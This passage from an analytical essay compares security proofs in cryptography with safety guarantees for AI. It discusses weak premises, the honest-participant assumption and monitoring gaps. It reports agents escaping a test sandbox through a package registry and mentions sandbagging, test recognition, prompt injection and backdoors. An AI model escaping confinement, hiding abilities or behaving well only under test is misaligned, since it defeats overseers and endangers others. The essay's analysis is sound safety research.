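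| WPA2 | The session key stays secret and the devices identify each other | Left out packet numbers and repeated messages | Vanhoef and Piessens, by making a device repeat a step | Never reset the packet number of a key in use |
| Cryspen's libraries | Parts of the code meet their specifications | Left out wrappers; included some wrong specifications and unchecked proofs | Kobeissi, by auditing code and proofs | Patches to the code |
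| Neural network certifier | Small changes to a certified image do not alter the answer | Assumed that the network never rounds | Murray, by searching for counterexamples | An allowance for rounding |
| Neural network verifiers | The same, for other networks | Assumed that the verifier has no bugs | Zhou and colleagues, with problems whose answers they knew | A corrected software library |
| Debate (not deployed) | Debaters who play well are nearly always correct | At risk: the training and the judge | No failure to report | None needed yet |
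| Provably safe AI (not deployed) | Nothing yet about a whole advanced AI system | At risk: the world model and the specification of harm | No failure to report | None needed yet |

The eight cases are all known failures, so they cannot show how often proofs fail. In six of them, the reasoning was valid at every step. The exceptions are Cryspen's libraries, where one lemma was false and nobody had run its proof, and the neural network verifiers, where a bug produced false proofs.

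### Four kinds of gap

The failures come from four kinds of gap, which need different remedies. This grouping is an interpretation, and some cases fit more than one kind.

The most common problem is a false premise, such as the assumption that a careless server can be trusted or that a neural network's arithmetic never rounds. The proof remains valid, and it applies again once somebody makes the premise true. Checking a premise requires knowledge of the system, and van Oorschot thought it unrealistic to expect any analysis tool to check every premise automatically.

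If the specification is wrong, a proof can have only true premises and still establish the wrong property. The FrodoKEM error was of this kind, and only test values from an independent source revealed it.

A proof may also leave out part of the system, as the WPA2 proofs left out the packet counter. Kang and Kim give an example from AI. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents built on an unreleased model in an isolated environment. The agents escaped through the package registry, a component that fetched software from the internet, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its tests, OpenAI had treated the registry only as a way to fetch software, but it could also be made to send other requests. Nobody had proved that the environment was secure, but Kang and Kim point out that a proof about the environment as tested would have been valid and the agents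 would still have escaped.

The remaining kind of gap is an error in the proof or in the tool that checks it. Cryspen's false lemma and the bugs in Lean's kernel are examples. An independently written second checker is a good defence against these errors but does nothing about the other three kinds of gap.

The simplified Otway–Rees protocol is hard to classify. Van Oorschot treated its incorrect idealisation as a different kind of failure from a false premise, and considered idealisation the most critical step in a BAN analysis because it is difficult to automate or prove correct. In the later logic SVO, the same mistake would be a false premise. A missing part can also be described as a false premise that the part does not matter. The distinction between false premises and omissions is still useful, because readers can dispute a written premise but may easily miss an omission.

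### Why perfect cryptography was a useful premise

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) observes that provable defences generally depend on a security assumption. The assumption might be that factoring large numbers is hard, in cryptography, or that attackers cannot tamper with certain trusted components, in an operating system. For AI agents, which use tools such as web browsers on a person's behalf, the paper says it is "unclear what the security assumption could be".

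Perfect cryptography had five features that help to explain its success as an assumption. The choice of these five is also an interpretation.

The assumption of perfect cryptography was explicit and narrow. Protocol analysts could state it in a sentence, and it concerned only one component, so they still had plenty to discover after making it. Paulson remarks that encryption is obviously not perfect, but that many protocols are flawed even if we assume it is.

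Many proofs also shared the premise of perfect cryptography. Any number of protocols could use the same cipher, so it was worth having specialists put a great deal of effort into testing it.

Independent experts then attacked ciphers for decades, and it was usually clear when they had succeeded. *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* gives an example from its author's internship in a software company's cryptography department. A colleague in another department had invented a random number generator and insisted on using it in a product. The intern, who had no experience breaking generators, quickly found a way to predict its output, and the inventor switched to an established one.

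The same kind of evidence supports the underlying mathematics. According to *Quantum Security of Cryptographic Primitives* (2017), a good hardness assumption is one whose failure would imply an unlikely and scientifically important breakthrough. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography now in use show that this is no guarantee.

The fifth feature is that theorems later supported the premise. Computational soundness results replaced the assumption that encryption is perfect with conditions a cryptographer could check.

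This support took time to accumulate. Public-key encryption was less than ten years old when Dolev and Yao published their model in 1983. Abadi and Rogaway's theorem came seventeen years later. A premise about AI therefore does not need all five features from the start, but there should be some way for it to acquire them.

### Six candidates for AI

The table applies the five tests to six premises that proofs about AI systems depend on. The verdicts are judgements based on evidence from the earlier cases, not published ratings.

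| Premise | Explicit? | Narrow? | Shared by many proofs? | Long attacked by independent experts? | Supported by theorems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only since about 2020 | Yes, for simple networks |
| Bounded input changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and attackers can exceed the bounds | No |
| Accurate world model | Once somebody writes it | No | Only some parts | Only the physics | Only in part |
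| Complete specification of harm | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reliable judge | Yes | Partly | Yes, within debate | Only for a few years | Only for random errors |
| Training produces the behaviour assumed | Yes | No | Yes | Only for a few years | No |

Exact arithmetic is the closest match to perfect cryptography. Murray's theorem identified conditions under which a result that assumes exact arithmetic carries over to the real calculation, roughly as computational soundness did for results that assume perfect cryptography. But a protocol can't keep anything secret without good encryption, while much less depends on exact arithmetic, since a neural network that calculated perfectly could still give a dangerous answer.

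A bound on input changes is equally explicit. It defines what a proof covers, and becomes a premise that could be false only when a developer assumes that real changes will stay within it. An attacker has no reason to stay within the bound, and nobody has an adequate bound for changes to text.

A world model has to be broad because it must cover everything that could affect safety. Some of its contents could have a track record as good as any cipher's. Physicists have tested the laws of mechanics for centuries, and many proofs could share those laws. The parts about people or a particular building have no such track record.

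All the debate theorems assume a reliable judge. They can allow for random errors by the judge but not for a consistent bias. Experiments with trained debaters have given mixed results.

The premise about training is harder still to support. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists ways the premise could fail, including AI systems that withhold abilities during training or learn to behave differently once deployed. The institute's *Learning Theory* warns that a system can do well by the measure used in training and still act unsafely in another setting. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson says there are hardly any theorems about what an AI system will do when a prompt is unlike anything in its training.

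Even a theorem about training might not be enough. UK AISI expects learning theory to guarantee that a system succeeds in all but a small fraction of cases. The usual theory treats these failures as random, but a sufficiently advanced AI system might be able to choose them. Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions, ten of which could do serious damage, and makes ten mistakes. If the mistakes fall at random, there is about a 1% chance that any of them affects a dangerous action. If the system chooses when to fail, it can make all ten mistakes on the dangerous actions. Cryptographic theorems avoid this problem because their small probability of failure comes from the random choice of a key, which the attacker does not control.

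A complete specification of harm has no such support. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* when they adapt the security game, one of cryptography's main tools. In their game, an adversary with stated powers, such as choosing prompts or adding training data, tries to make an AI system produce a result that fails a test called φ, which requires the result to be both helpful and harmless.

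The game makes the adversary's powers precise, but Villa and colleagues have to assume that φ exists. They say that no algorithm can define whether a general-purpose AI system's answer is correct or useful. If somebody asks when their next meeting is, the answer "the one which follows your current meeting" is correct but useless. They also note that users, developers and regulators may disagree about what φ should require.

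Theorems that let a weak verifier check a powerful but untrustworthy prover all need a mathematical statement to check. Aaronson similarly suggests that turning "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" into such a statement may be 90% of the problem. The cryptographer Vaikuntanathan surveys attacks on AI safety measures in *Cryptography and AI* and remarks that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment".

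Christodorescu and colleagues discuss the narrower aim of making an AI agent keep instructions separate from data. Operating systems do something similar by marking each region of memory as writable or executable, but not both. For agents, the separation would stop many prompt injections, in which an attacker hides commands in something the agent will read, such as an email. Many proofs could use this separation as a premise.

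The separation between instructions and data is difficult to define, because agents sometimes need to follow instructions they find in data, such as a tool's manual. Developers have trained AI systems to tell the difference, but attackers have found ways round the training. False information could still mislead an agent that never obeyed a hidden command, since the agent has to use the data in its reasoning.

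### The honest-participant premise as a rival

Lowe's attack suggests a different analogue. The assumption of perfect cryptography held throughout the attack, which succeeded because a legitimate participant broke the rules. In an AI safety argument, the corresponding premise would be that the AI system itself is honest.

Much supports this comparison. Like Charlie, an AI system working inside a company has an account on the network, a reason to be there and access that an outsider lacks. BAN logic assumes that anyone who says something believes it, and a developer who relies on an AI system's statements about its own aims makes the same assumption. Aaronson expects any AI system from a reputable company to have said in testing that it wants to be helpful and honest. The question is whether it will continue to act accordingly, or whether it recognised the test and said what the testers wanted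 to hear.

The premise can also become false without anyone revising the proof. Needham and Schroeder's assumption was more reasonable on one organisation's network than on the commercial internet. Similarly, a developer might assess an AI system that only answers questions and later allow it to send emails and spend money.

Protocol analysts, however, were able to drop the premise that participants are honest. Lowe added Bob's name to one message, which protected Alice and Bob whatever Charlie did, so he did not have to make Charlie honest or estimate how likely he was to cheat. Alice and Bob also did not need Charlie's help, whereas a company uses an AI system because it wants the system's work.

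Dishonesty is also easy to define in a protocol, because the protocol specifies every message that Charlie should send. Most AI systems have no such rules. To say exactly what an honest and harmless AI system would do, a developer would need much of the missing specification of harm, and would then have to show that training had produced such a system.

The honest-participant premise is therefore the better guide to how a safety argument might fail, because the argument may depend on the good behaviour of the system it is about. It is a poor substitute for perfect cryptography, which analysts could rely on in their proofs. Protocol designers learned not to rely on participants being honest, and AI developers can try to avoid relying on an AI system's good behaviour by verifying the software through which it acts. But that works only if the system has no other way to affect the outside world.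 According to Kang and Kim, the agents in the July escape had another way, because the monitoring did not cover the package registry.

### Where the comparison weakens

Several writers have recommended cryptography as a model for AI safety. Tegmark and Omohundro admire its methods for describing adversaries and proving security against them, and want engineers to extend this way of thinking to hardware. Yudkowsky, in *AI safety mindset*, argues that both fields must prepare for an intelligence that may find flaws nobody foresaw. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* proposes using cryptographic hardness to study what AI systems can hide.

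Yudkowsky's argument already contains one difference between cryptography and AI safety. Cryptographers assume that an adversary exists, while the passage quoted in *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* is about designing an AI system so that it does not become one. Training does not search for the weak point in a safety method as a codebreaker would, so a method that usually produces a well-behaved AI system could be valuable even though a cipher that usually kept secrets would be useless. This argument is weaker once an AI system is in use, because attackers can then look for inputs that make it misbehave, and so could any system that turned out to be hostile.

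Protocols are also much simpler than AI systems. The core of the Needham–Schroeder protocol is three messages, and its designers chose every part of them. Developers choose how to train an AI system, but they do not write the rules it follows. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the same prompt can produce different outputs, and that a language model can do so many different tasks that an analyst has no single program to examine.

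Even the correct limits on an agent depend on its task, whereas a protocol's specification normally stays the same from one run to the next. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to comment on an issue in a software project, so the agent should be able to write in that comment box and do nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the appropriate permissions change.

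Testing is also less informative for AI systems than for protocols. A protocol behaves the same way whether or not anyone is analysing it, so an attack that FDR finds in an accurate model will also work on the real protocol. An AI system that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

The two fields also differ in how easily they can settle an argument. *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* says that a "clean attack" is rarely possible on the philosophical ideas behind AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the right aims, because someone determined to defend an idea can accept its strange consequences. There is also no accepted standard library to use instead. Precise claims about AI, such as Murray's certificates, are easier to settle because a single counterexample can refute them. Vaikuntanathan also describes the working habits of cryptography as adversarial and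 led by theory, and those of machine learning as optimistic and led by experiment.

Cryptography can even make AI systems harder to check. Vaikuntanathan cites results showing that an AI system can get forbidden content past a filter less powerful than itself. Other results show that an inspector may have no practical way to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a system behaves. In these cases, the difficulty of a mathematical problem protects whoever is hiding something. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues have shown that an inspector can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, although their theorems cover only certain kinds of classifier.

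AI developers have one advantage over Alice and Bob, who could see only the messages Charlie sent. A developer can copy an AI system, run it again under different conditions and examine its internal calculations. If researchers learned to interpret those calculations reliably, they could test the premise that the system is honest more directly than by asking it questions. Aaronson thinks this work may be the clearest opportunity for theoretical computer scientists to contribute, but he expects that someone could use cryptography to hide some information about a network's behaviour in its weights.
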